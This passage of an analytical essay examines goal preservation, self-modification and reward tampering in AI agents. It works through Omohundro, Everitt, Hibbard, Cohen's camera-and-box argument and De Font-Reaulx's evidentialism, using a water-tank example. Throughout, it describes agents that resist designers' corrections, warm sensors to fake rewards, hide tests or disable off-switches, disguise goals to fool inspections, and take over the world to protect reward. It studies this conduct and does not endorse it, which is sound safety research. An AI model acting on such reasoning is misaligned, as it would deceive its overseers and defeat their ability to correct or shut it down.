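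In this model, each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the utility function or policy that the agent will use at the next step. The agent stays as it is if it selects its current one again. The model unrealistically lets an agent make any change to itself at any time, but a proof that an agent won't modify itself under those conditions also covers agents with fewer opportunities to do so.

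To value an action, the agent needs a utility function to score the future and a policy to predict its later actions. It could use its present ones or the ones the action would install. Let h′ be the history after the action and the next percept, E the expected value, and V(h′, π) the value of following policy π from h′, calculated by the same rule.

| Agent | Value of an action | Attitude to self-modification |
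|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u_next(h′) + γV(h′, π_now)] | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | E[u_now(h′) + γV(h′, π_now)] | Indifferent |
| Realistic | E[u_now(h′) + γV(h′, π_next)] | Avoids harmful changes |

For the ignorant and realistic agents, u_now stays fixed however far ahead they look.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future with the utility function it will have by then. The paper proves that its best policy is to install a function that returns 1 for every history, which earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. For example, a chess agent might find a bug in its text interface and submit a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. It would then have no reason to play well, and in the worst case it would care only about surviving to keep receiving that utility.

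An *ignorant* agent evaluates the future with its current utility function but assumes that it will keep following its current policy even if it rewrites that function. It therefore assigns the same value to two actions that differ only in the rewrite, and may damage itself by accident.

A *realistic* agent predicts what its rewritten self would do and judges that behavior by its current utility function. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. It can still accept harmless changes, such as faster code. The chess agent, if realistic, would leave its utility function alone, because a self satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

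This is the result Omohundro wanted, but it also means that if the designers got the original function wrong, the realistic agent resists their attempts to correct it. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. As Everitt and colleagues note, the agent could still alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Similarly, a realistic tank agent with the signal goal would keep that goal and tamper with the thermometer by warming the probe.

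Real learning systems may not meet the theorem's conditions. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), agents that act without a model of the world do not judge future scenarios by their current utility function, and methods such as Q-learning do not predict how a modification would affect later behaviour. A learned reward function might even rate its own modification favourably. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) relaxes the assumption that the agent is perfect. If the agent sometimes picks suboptimal actions, self-modification can make its alignment deteriorate exponentially, but inaccurate knowledge alone does not. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which builds a realistic agent, reports simulations in which the agent fails to preserve its reward function. Changing the function gets a lower score, which discourages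 the change but does not rule it out.

### Goals about the agent's model of the world

An agent has less reason to falsify its own evidence if its goal is about the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) responded to an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with whatever it likes. They argued that a reinforcement learner would use the box because it provides the maximum reward at every step, while unaltered observations provide less on average.

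Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the model of the environment that the agent has learned, and to treat observations only as evidence about that model's hidden states. Let *q* be the model, *h* the history of actions and observations, and *z* a possible sequence of hidden states. Then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

In one of his examples, the agent can observe a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. Overwriting its observations would force it to guess blindly and lower its average to 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

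Hibbard demonstrates this by example, without a general proof, and the demonstration depends on an assumption about how the goal is specified. Designers can't know in advance what the agent's model will look like, so they have to state the goal as a specification that the agent later matches to something in its model. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match nothing, or several things. For the tank, "whatever was at 20 when the reward came" matches both the water and the probe. A utility function about the probe's temperature would be just as model-based as one about the water's. An agent that had it would want accurate beliefs about the probe, and it would warm the probe.

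Hibbard also proves that his agent won't rewrite its utility function if the discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The 2016 paper drops the last condition and shows that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy makes no changes.

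### Judging plans by the current reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to agents whose reward function is a program that may change while they run. Let S_t be the state of the world at time *t* and Θ_t the reward function in place at that time. A standard reinforcement learner maximises Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), so it can gain by changing Θ. They propose that an agent planning at time *k* should maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent then scores every future state with the reward function it has while planning, so switching to a more generous function later adds nothing to the total.

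The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent comes near, and the agent can also step on tiles that flip the rewards. A standard learner makes both objects valuable and collects everything. An agent that plans with its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.

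A variant plans as if it would always pursue its current reward. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. This agent resembles the ignorant agent of 2016, but here its ignorance is useful. However, it also fails to protect its reward function from accidents, and would walk across the tiles if they lay on the shortest route. For the tank, this design would at least let the designers settle the goal later without resistance.

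The agent has to consult the reward function itself. Many systems instead learn to predict reward from experience and plan with the prediction. This looks similar but is less safe, because a predictor that has seen a few tampered rewards will learn that tampering yields high reward. Everitt and colleagues also treat tampering with the *input* to the reward function as a separate problem and adopt Hibbard's solution to it. They add that an agent's model may not clearly separate the world from the instruments that observe it. Someone still has to attach the reward to the right concept, such as actual diamonds rather than pictures of diamonds taped over the camera.

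### A free rewrite for the tank agent

All these results assume a goal that already gives each future a definite score. The realistic agent needs u_now, Hibbard's agent needs a specification with one match, and an agent that plans with its current reward function needs that function to assign a value to a warmed probe. The tank agent's goal is indeterminate about the warmed probe, so it provides none of these.

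Suppose someone lets the tank agent rewrite its utility function without penalty. It may install the outcome goal or the signal goal, and its successor will then act on that goal. If the agent is hedonistic, the indeterminacy makes no difference, because its present goal doesn't appear in the formula for valuing the rewrite. Given the chance, it would install the function that always returns 1, which would replace its indeterminate goal with a definite goal about neither water nor thermometers. If the agent is ignorant, both rewrites have the same value whichever completion of its present goal we use, so it might install either.

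The realistic agent protects a definite goal well, but here it has to score the successors by its present goal, which has two completions.

| Rewrite | What the successor does | Score on the outcome goal | Score on the signal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the outcome goal | Heats the water | 7 | 7 |
| Install the signal goal | Warms the probe | −1 | 9 |

Each completion favours installing itself, so Omohundro's argument applies to each one separately but gives no reason to prefer one over another. The numbers are the same as in the choice between the heater and the probe, so the power to rewrite itself only makes the agent face that choice earlier. Declining the offer doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent will still do something about the water, perhaps out of habit, and its score will depend on what it does.

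The tank agent does have some reason to settle on one goal. Omohundro points out that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. An agent can also lose value because of a gap in its preferences. Suppose the tank agent has scheduled the outcome rewrite for tonight. A trader offers to swap it for the signal rewrite, and since the agent ranks neither above the other, it may agree. The trader then offers to swap back for a fee of 0.5, and it may agree again. It now expects 6.5 on both completions, when it could have had 7 on both by refusing to trade. Committing to either goal would prevent this, and so would a policy of never accepting anything worse on both completions than an option it has already given up. The threat of exploitation gives the agent a reason to be consistent, but no reason to choose the goal about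 the water over the goal about the thermometer.

### Rules for breaking the tie

The agent could give each completion one vote, which produces a tie if there are only two. But if a third possible completion is that the agent cares about the copy of the reading in a log file, the signal side wins two to one. The result then depends on how finely someone divides up the signal, which is no basis for choosing a goal.

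*Minimax regret* is a more serious candidate. An option's regret on a given completion is how far it falls short of the best option on that completion. The rule chooses the option whose largest regret across completions is smallest.

| Rewrite | Largest regret if heating costs 3 | Largest regret if heating costs 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Install the outcome goal | 9 − 7 = 2 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 |
| Install the signal goal | 7 − (−1) = 8 | 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 |

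At the original cost the rule picks the outcome goal, and at a cost of 9.5 it picks the signal goal. If heating costs *c*, the largest regret is *c* − 1 for the outcome goal and 11 − *c* for the signal goal, so the choice switches at *c* = 6. The agent that cares equally about the water and the reading switches at the same point, because minimax regret always picks the option with the higher total score when there are two options and two completions that disagree about them. This is equivalent to giving each completion equal weight.

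However, an agent that rewrites itself on a day when heating costs 9.5, without considering later prices, will give its successor only the signal goal. Because that goal is permanent, the successor will keep warming the probe when the price falls back to 3, even though the original rule would then have chosen the water.

If the agent may also randomise, then under minimax regret it should choose its goal by lottery. At the original cost, installing the outcome goal with probability 0.8 gives an expected regret of 1.6 on either completion, whereas the best maximum regret without randomising is 2.

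A cautious agent that compares worst cases would heat the water, and the same rule favours the outcome goal even when heating subtracts 9.5 from the score (0.5 against −1). Heating the water also produces the right reading, so it succeeds on either completion, whereas warming the probe can fail completely. This seems to me the best reason to hope that a cautious agent would choose the intended outcome, though it also depends on how we compare the scores.

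### Where a common scale comes from

Minimax regret compares 2 points on the signal goal with 8 points on the outcome goal. But an agent with a definite utility function makes the same choices if we multiply all its utilities by 5 or subtract 20 from each. So the behavior of a purely signal-directed agent doesn't show which version of its utilities we should compare with the outcome goal.

Multiplying the signal goal's scores by 5 raises the regret of installing the outcome goal from 2 to 10. This exceeds the regret of 8 for installing the signal goal, so minimax regret now picks the signal goal. Comparing worst cases still favors the outcome goal after this change, but not after subtracting 20 from each of the signal goal's scores. The worst result is then −13 for installing the outcome goal and −11 for installing the signal goal, so the cautious agent chooses to tamper.

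In the tank example, the payoff table sets the scale by assigning 10 to success on either goal and deducting the same amount for energy under both. Energy could serve as a common measure only if a unit of it matters as much to an agent that wants warm water as to one that wants a reading of 20, which is an assumption about the goals in dispute.

A convention could also supply the scale. Everitt and colleagues keep all utilities between 0 and 1, which is harmless for an agent with a single utility function. If we stretch each completion so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0, and only the two rewrites are available, both largest regrets become 1 and the tie returns. Suppose the agent can also choose a rewrite that makes it sit idle, which scores 0 on both original scales. With heating at 9.5, the largest regrets become about 0.94 for installing the outcome goal and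 1 for installing the signal goal, so the rule picks the outcome goal, where it had picked the signal goal before. The idle rewrite breaks the tie even though it is never the best choice on either completion.

The agent's training history is perhaps the best source. Both completions have to fit the rewards it received, and if they reproduce the actual numbers, they assign the same value to an ordinary success. But training may have taught the agent only how to rank actions, not how large the rewards were. Even if it did learn the numbers, they don't cover a warmed probe in cold water, which never occurred in training. One signal goal might assign that case 10 and another 100, and both would fit the training rewards perfectly. With the second, the regret of installing the outcome goal rises to 92.

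So somebody or something has to choose the scale. If the designers choose it, they settle the goal indirectly and might as well say directly that they meant the water. If they don't, the scale will probably come from some detail of how the agent stores and compares numbers.

### Why the choice would last

If the agent picks a bad goal by one of these rules, it might not correct the choice as it gets smarter. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* explains why. Yudkowsky uses this term for a way in which self-modifying agents can differ while each wants to stay as it is. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want those people to die. An agent that only wants paperclips would refuse a pill that would make it care about people, for the same kind of reason.

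A self-improving agent has a reason to fix its ignorance of general relativity whatever it wants, but wanting paperclips doesn't look like an error to the agent that wants them. Similarly, a tank agent that has installed either goal will reject the other, given the numbers in the first example. The outcome-directed agent expects 7 if it stays and −1 if it switches, while the signal-directed agent expects 9 if it stays and 7 if it switches. Both goals are reflectively stable once the agent has them, so stability doesn't determine which one it should have chosen.

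An agent that changes itself only when the change is better on both completions would also keep its open goal, but only because it lacks a sufficient reason to change, whereas Gandhi wants to stay peaceful. An outside offer could therefore persuade it. The outcome rewrite would be better on both completions if it came with something worth more than 2 on the signal goal. The signal rewrite would have to come with something worth more than 8 on the outcome goal.

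A commenter on the article suggests building agents that defer to human judgement on such matters, or to what humans would conclude after reflection. The agent would then replace its interim settings with the ones people endorsed. This is promising for the tank, because its designers know they meant the water. Someone objects in a reply that the difficulty may reappear inside the agent's model of human judgement, which could fit everything people approved in training and still go wrong in an unusual case.

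Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep even a definite goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. A short defence of the argument, *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, grants that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but denies that giving it up is irrational. The obvious reply is that the agent still has the goal when it chooses to abandon it. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't affect the theorem about realistic agents, since they maximise their present utility function by definition. But it would mean that a rational agent needn't be built that way, so a tank agent that had settled on one goal might later drop it without making a mistake.

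### When other agents can see the goal

Omohundro allowed for exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might delete parts of its utility function that it expects never to use, to save memory, or add a desire for revenge and reveal it to deter attackers. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would give up some of its goals rather than be destroyed.

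In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the cases that involve other agents. They argue that an agent will want to change its utility function when it expects to do better by its *old* function as a result. This usually requires that it cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its goal. Acting as the new goal recommends while keeping the old one is not always enough, because others sometimes respond to the goal itself. For example, if an agent promises Alice a reward for cooperating, she knows it will have no reason to give her the reward once she has cooperated. If it visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, she can trust it, and both may gain.

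The same mechanism can settle an open goal. Suppose the designers inspect the tank agent after the rewrite and, if they find the signal goal, switch it off before it acts, so that it scores 0. If they detect the signal goal with probability *d*, installing it is worth 9(1 − *d*) on the signal goal. This is less than the 7 from installing the outcome goal when *d* is above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Installing the outcome goal scores higher on the outcome goal whatever the value of *d*. Above that threshold, it therefore scores higher on both completions, and the agent needs neither a tie-breaking rule nor a common scale.

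The inspection has to be hard to fool. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent would do better still if it could convince others that it had changed when it hadn't, or hide a mechanism that later restored its old goal. A tank agent could disguise the signal goal to bring *d* back below 22 per cent.

They also warn that a series of sensible changes can end badly. A paperclip maximiser allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and both agree to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A third agent, which wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They accept because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximiser has now agreed, in two steps, to oppose its original goal. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that was worse by that original goal. A tank agent with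 an open goal has no definite original goal to check changes against, though it could refuse changes that were worse on every completion.

Miller and colleagues do not count wireheading as a change of goal. They say that if an agent manipulates the internal meter that records its progress, we were mistaken about its goal, which was a high number on the meter all along. This describes an agent with an underdetermined goal well. But if the tank agent's goal was indeterminate until it installed the signal goal, "all along" would be false, because the rewrite created the goal that the tampering later revealed.

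Pressure from others can also favour agents that pursue the signal. The paper argues that in a competitive enough environment, agents may give up almost all of their original goals for ones that help them survive. If the tank agent's customers can see only the thermometer and the energy bill, and replace any agent that spends more than 2, they will replace an agent that heats the water with one that warms the probe.

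## An agent that asks what its reward shows

An agent with an open goal could look for evidence about what its rewards meant instead of changing its code. The tank agent might run an experiment to find out whether its reward depended on the warm water or on the reading. Researchers have described two agents that reason about their reward in this way. One runs the experiment and then tampers, while the other has no reason to tamper because a reward it produced itself would give it no information.

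### The box and the camera

The first agent comes from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. The number is always correct, which removes the usual worry that designers have measured the wrong thing. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect that reward.

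After some experience, at least two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Other hypotheses fall in between, such as that reward equals the number sent down the wire after the program has read the image.

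The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. Because the camera feeds the program, the reward will be 1 whatever the box shows, which refutes the box hypothesis. The agent now expects the most reward from controlling what the camera sees for as long as possible. Everitt and colleagues would class this as tampering with the input to the reward function. The function's code stays intact, so an agent that plans with its current reward function could do it too.

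The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well it has to guess early what earns points in each game, and check.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will give up some reward now for information that earns more later.
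3. It does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as vastly more likely than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing costs little.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents whenever winning is possible.

The third assumption fails for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a routine in that computer that evaluates the game, so a rational chess program would spend no time on the second hypothesis. But an agent that works in the physical world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

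The first four assumptions lead to the test, and the last two to permanent tampering. Cohen thinks people would switch off an agent that tampered on a small scale, so this would be a poor way to maximise long-run reward. Overwriting the memory cell that holds the reward would work no better, because people could reset the machine the next day. He concludes that the agent would have to take over the world first, and would then use all the energy it could get to protect its reward. Other AI systems set to guard the agent would be little help if they also wanted reward, because it could offer them as much as they liked not to interfere.

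### What the test is worth

Suppose the agent will act for 100 steps and honest work earns 0.6 a step. If reward follows the camera, covering it with the paper earns 1 a step. If reward follows the box, the one-step test earns 0 and the agent then goes back to work. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the camera hypothesis.

Never testing earns 60 either way. Testing earns 100 if reward follows the camera, and 99 × 0.6 = 59.4 if it follows the box. The agent therefore tests when

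100*p* + 59.4(1 − *p*) > 60,

which holds when *p* is above 0.6/40.6, or about 0.015. An agent that is 98 per cent sure its reward follows the box should still run the test, because a mistake costs 0.6 and a success gains 40.

With *n* steps in place of 100, the threshold is 0.6/(0.4*n* + 0.6).

| Steps the agent cares about | Camera probability above which it tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
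| 100 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000015 |

This is why Cohen lists short-sightedness among the possible remedies. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little time to profit from what it learns. He adds that a clock usually marks the end of the period in which rewards count, so designers should also ask how long the agent would need to break the clock.

Supervision raises the threshold as well. Suppose that with probability 0.1 the operators notice the test and switch the agent off for the remaining 99 steps. Testing is then worth 90.1 if reward follows the camera and about 53.5 if it follows the box, and the threshold rises to about 0.18. If the chance of detection exceeds about 40 per cent, the agent does better by working honestly even when it is certain that reward follows the camera. It also has a reason to hide the test or disable the switch, and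 the fifth and sixth assumptions are relevant to that.

A pessimistic agent doesn't test. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that judges each plan by its worst result under any reasonably plausible hypothesis. In the example, the worst result of never testing is 60 and the worst result of testing is 59.4, so the agent keeps working whatever the value of *p*, as long as the box hypothesis is plausible enough to count. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act in its place and learns from what follows.

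Another remedy is to imitate people instead of searching for reward. A *quantiliser* goes slightly further and imitates people's better performances, for instance the top tenth of their usual results. Cohen worries that this could fail when the agent is uncertain how people act. Its model of people may give a one-in-a-million chance to many things no person would do, because it can't rule them out. If the designers then ask for the best result in a trillion, those acts are as available to the agent as human ones, and it is maximising again.

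### Whether the agent wants the reward

Cohen's agent has a definite goal from the start, to maximise its future reward, and is uncertain only about what in the world produces that reward. The paper test resolves this uncertainty without settling anything about the agent's values. In the terms used for the tank, the agent had a signal goal all along and learned how to pursue it. We could apply the argument to an agent whose goal is open only by assuming what that goal is.

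Several replies to Cohen make a related point. His post *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* assigns probabilities to the paper's assumptions. One commenter replied with the example of a monk who works out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but declines to try them because they would redirect his goals. The monk has formed the right hypothesis about where reward comes from, as the first assumption requires, but he doesn't seek the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues more generally that training on reward need not produce an agent that prefers reward to the task.

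Cohen answers that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks must treat some observation as information about what it should do. In a new video game, that observation is the score. If the agent uses the score to refine its idea of success and then pursues success, it acts as a reward maximiser whatever its deeper motive. He compares this to predicting what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, which doesn't require knowing his motive.

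The commenter objected that a player may learn from the score what a game is about without wanting points from cheating. Such a player maximises reward only if "reward" means the score it would have received without cheating. Another reader pointed out that an agent that hacks its score will not be very good at the games, so being good at them can hardly require being an agent that hacks its score.

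These objections show that an agent can learn from a signal without pursuing it, but not that training would produce the fair player, which scores no better than the cheat while cheating is impossible. Cohen would describe the fair player as an agent with a very strong initial bias towards one hypothesis about reward. He thinks this wording is useful because it makes designers ask where the bias would come from.

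The post also argues from the six assumptions that everyone would die. The first commenter accepted that an advanced agent might interfere with its reward but couldn't see how the rest followed without more premises.

### Reward as evidence of something else

The fair player needs to care about something other than the score. Paul de Font-Reaulx's talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) proposes a general account of such agents. It concerns human and animal minds, and starts from what he calls the puzzle of reward. Whatever plays the part of reward in a mind drives learning, so it has to be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce. But it is also supposed to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

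According to *nativism*, reward is the innate signal that food, sex or injury sets off. This fits reward's role in learning, but it implies that science and love are only means of producing the signal, and that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. According to the *goal-based view*, reward is the satisfaction of goals the agent has acquired, such as proving a theorem. This gives the agent something sensible to aim at, but acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning already needs a target, so the view leads to a regress.

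In De Font-Reaulx's solution, *evidentialism*, the reward signal is evidence of a hidden quantity, *basic value*, and the agent aims at that quantity rather than at the signal. He compares this with sight. Light on the retina changes our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina.

The formal version changes the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, an agent in state *s* takes action *a*, moves to state *s′* and receives reward *r*, and its aim is to maximise the discounted sum of those rewards. In the evidentialist model, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each step. The agent never sees θ. It sees an observation *o*, whose probability depends on the step and on θ, and updates its beliefs *b* by Bayes' rule:

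b_new(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) · b_old(θ).

It then values a plan by averaging over θ, weighted by *b*. If the model is well specified and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, the beliefs concentrate on the true parameter, θ*. The standard model is the special case in which the observation always equals the basic value and the agent knows this.

### Why a self-made signal teaches nothing

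De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational agent of this kind does not wirehead, because wireheading would produce misleading evidence about the agent's target.

Suppose either warm water or cold water is valuable, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It warms the water and gets a reward signal. An untampered signal would appear with probability 0.9 if warm water is valuable and 0.1 if cold water is. The ratio of these probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*, is 9, so the agent's confidence in warm water rises to 0.9. If the agent instead sends itself the signal, the signal appears with probability 1 whichever kind of water is valuable, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent's confidence stays at 0.5.

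Partial control of the signal also makes it less informative. If the agent's interference succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the signal is otherwise honest, the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.82. Their ratio falls to about 1.2, and seeing the reward raises the agent's confidence only to 0.54. An agent that still has something to learn about value therefore has a reason to protect the channel from interference, including its own.

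This protection depends on two conditions. One is that the agent aims at basic value itself, not at its own later estimate of it. An agent that maximised the later estimate would fool itself to raise that estimate, like the hedonistic agent that installs a generous utility function.

The other condition is that the agent keeps track of where its signals come from. De Font-Reaulx shows that an agent can use temporal-difference learning instead of Bayes' rule. This standard method moves an estimate of value towards each new signal plus the estimated value of what comes next. It works if the signal is right on average about the basic value of each step, but signals the agent makes itself are not. Suppose that honest work has an estimated value of 0.6, warming the probe starts at 0, and each signal moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the signal's value. If we ignore what comes next,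 nine tampered signals of 1 raise the estimate for warming the probe to 0.61, so the agent now prefers to tamper.

A temporal-difference learner performs the same calculation whether we describe its reward as the target or as evidence of the target, so the description alone can't prevent wireheading. De Font-Reaulx also relies on the ability to correct the estimate directly by reasoning. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less without tasting it. An agent that could do this might lower its estimate for the probe once it understood how the signal arose.

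### The same experiment with a different result

Cohen also calls reward evidence about the agent's goal, and Cohen and colleagues describe their agent as making observations that inform it about its goal. Both accounts therefore treat reward as evidence, but they differ in whether the agent's hypotheses allow the signal to be wrong.

The paper test makes this visible. Suppose the box shows 0.3, the agent covers the camera with a 1, and the reward is 1.

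| | Probability of that reward on the box hypothesis | Probability of that reward on the camera hypothesis | Effect of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's agent asks what its reward equals | 0 | 1 | Refutes the box hypothesis |
| An evidentialist agent asks what its reward is evidence of | 1 | 1 | None |

For Cohen's agent, the box hypothesis is that reward always equals the number on the box, so one exception refutes it. The evidentialist agent's version is that the number on the box is what matters and that the camera usually reports it. Fooling the camera doesn't refute this version, because an agent that believed it would expect exactly the reward it then receives.

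The evidentialist agent learns nothing about value from the test, so a longer future doesn't make the test more attractive. Let *p* now be the probability that what the camera sees is itself valuable. Tampering for 100 steps is worth 100*p*, and honest work is worth 60, so the agent tampers only if *p* is above 0.6. The threshold is the same over a million steps. At *p* = 0.1, Cohen's agent runs the test, which it values at about 63.5, while the evidentialist agent values tampering at 10 and keeps working.

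However, the genuine rewards in training don't favor either hypothesis, and neither does the one the agent produces itself. The camera always showed the number on the box during training, so every reward was equally probable on both hypotheses and *p* stayed at its starting value. De Font-Reaulx's claim that rational agents of this kind don't wirehead assumes that *p* starts at zero, because his definition rules out the signal being the target. An evidentialist agent that started with *p* at 0.7 would follow the same update rule and cover the camera.

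### Related designs

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) had already proposed an agent that uses its reward to learn a utility function. The agent still needs a constraint on its actions, because learning about value from reward does not by itself remove the incentive to wirehead. The paper defines this constraint in terms of the agent's beliefs, so the designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading.

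The tank illustrates how such a constraint could work. From what it knows about lamps and thermometers, the agent predicts that warming the probe will certainly bring a reward. From its beliefs about value, it predicts that cold water probably deserves none. The designers could forbid any action on which the two predictions disagree. This would rule out warming the probe, provided the agent already had an opinion about cold water that didn't come from the thermometer.

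One of two other precedents De Font-Reaulx cites is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016. A person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. The hidden quantity is definite, since it is the person's own values, and the robot gains nothing by sending itself a reward.

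Cohen thinks a similar ambiguity arises when an agent infers goals from human behaviour. The agent sees people's actions only through a machine's records of them. It may conclude that people acted to benefit themselves and others, or that they acted to put records of human-like behaviour into the machine, since their actions reliably did that too. An agent that drew the second conclusion would seize the machine and keep feeding it such records. Cohen allows that this hypothesis is perhaps easier to dismiss here than in the case of the camera, since it is an odd thing for people to have wanted.

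The other precedent is the *corrupted reward channel*, which Tom Everitt and others formalised in 2017. Each state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, which differ wherever something has corrupted the channel. The agent's success depends on the true rewards, but it sees only the observed ones. For the tank, warm water and cold water with a warmed probe both give an observed reward of 1. If corruption could occur anywhere, the true rewards might be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 in both cases, and the agent could not find out which by taking more readings. It needs either some knowledge of where corruption happens, such as that lamps can warm probes, or another source of information about the same state.

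### What fixes the hidden quantity

The convergence results assume that there is a true parameter θ*. If the tank agent's goal is indeterminate, no fact yet settles whether θ* concerns the water or the reading, so the agent's beliefs have no true value to converge on. The agent may not even have a definite starting probability *p*.

De Font-Reaulx considers a version of this worry, that he must believe in objective values. He replies that basic value is whatever quantity plays a certain role in the mind, driving motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats it as a separate question whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate.

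Psychology may reasonably treat that question separately, but it is the one that matters for the tank. Calling a self-made signal misleading implies that there is something it misleads the agent about. A defender could reply that Kurt might dismiss visions he had brought on with a drug, even though there is no holiness for them to misrepresent, because his rules about what counts as evidence are enough to stop him from chasing visions. Similarly, an agent with an open goal could refuse to count signals it produced itself as evidence, and so rule out one completion, even though nothing yet determined which of the others was right.

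Evidentialism rules out only the reward itself as a target. In the tank, the reward is the last link in a chain that runs from the water through the probe and the reading. An agent that takes its reward to be evidence of something else has no reason to fake the reward, but it may take the reward to be evidence of the reading, or of the probe's temperature. In the second case, it will leave the display and its reward signal alone and warm the probe. Designers have to rule out the reading and the probe's temperature as targets by some other means.

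A reward signal can mislead an agent even when nobody has tampered with it. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose true target is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. The signal is systematically wrong, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, so the agent's estimates do not converge on the truth. The agent can correct for this only if it already considers such an error possible and has other evidence to compare with the signal.

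### What in training would favour either reading

Training can teach an agent to distrust a particular signal. If the designers sometimes warm the probe and then base the reward on a hand measurement, the agent learns to treat the thermometer as evidence. But the reward now depends on the hand measurement, as it did on the second weather station, and distrusting that measurement never earned the agent more reward in training.

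Cohen discusses a similar idea for the camera. Designers could hold up the paper themselves and press a button to show that the resulting reward doesn't count. The camera hypothesis would then fit the evidence only in a longer form, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. Enough such complications might make the agent disregard the hypothesis, and Cohen would like people to study whether that is feasible. Over a million steps, designers would have to push the probability of the camera hypothesis below about 1.5 in a million to keep Cohen's agent from testing it, whereas for an evidentialist agent anything below 0.6 would do.

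It also matters whether the agent can see its reward while it acts. If reward only adjusts the network between episodes and never appears among the agent's inputs, the agent can't compare hypotheses by observing it. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use on tasks where they have to learn the goal along the way. An agent trained on many unfamiliar games with a visible score gets constant practice in using the score to work out its aim, which is equally useful whether it plays fairly or cheats.

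The type of learning algorithm doesn't determine whether an agent optimises reward. One contribution to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that a method without a model of the world can produce an agent that does, and that a method with one can produce an agent that doesn't. The result depends on the data, the computing power and how far training has gone. In an exchange about the evidential reading of reward, a sceptic asked which existing algorithms treat reward as evidence, and was told that no well-known one fits closely, though some Bayesian methods could be adapted. So for now, designers who want an evidentialist agent would have to build one on purpose or hope that a network learns to imitate one.

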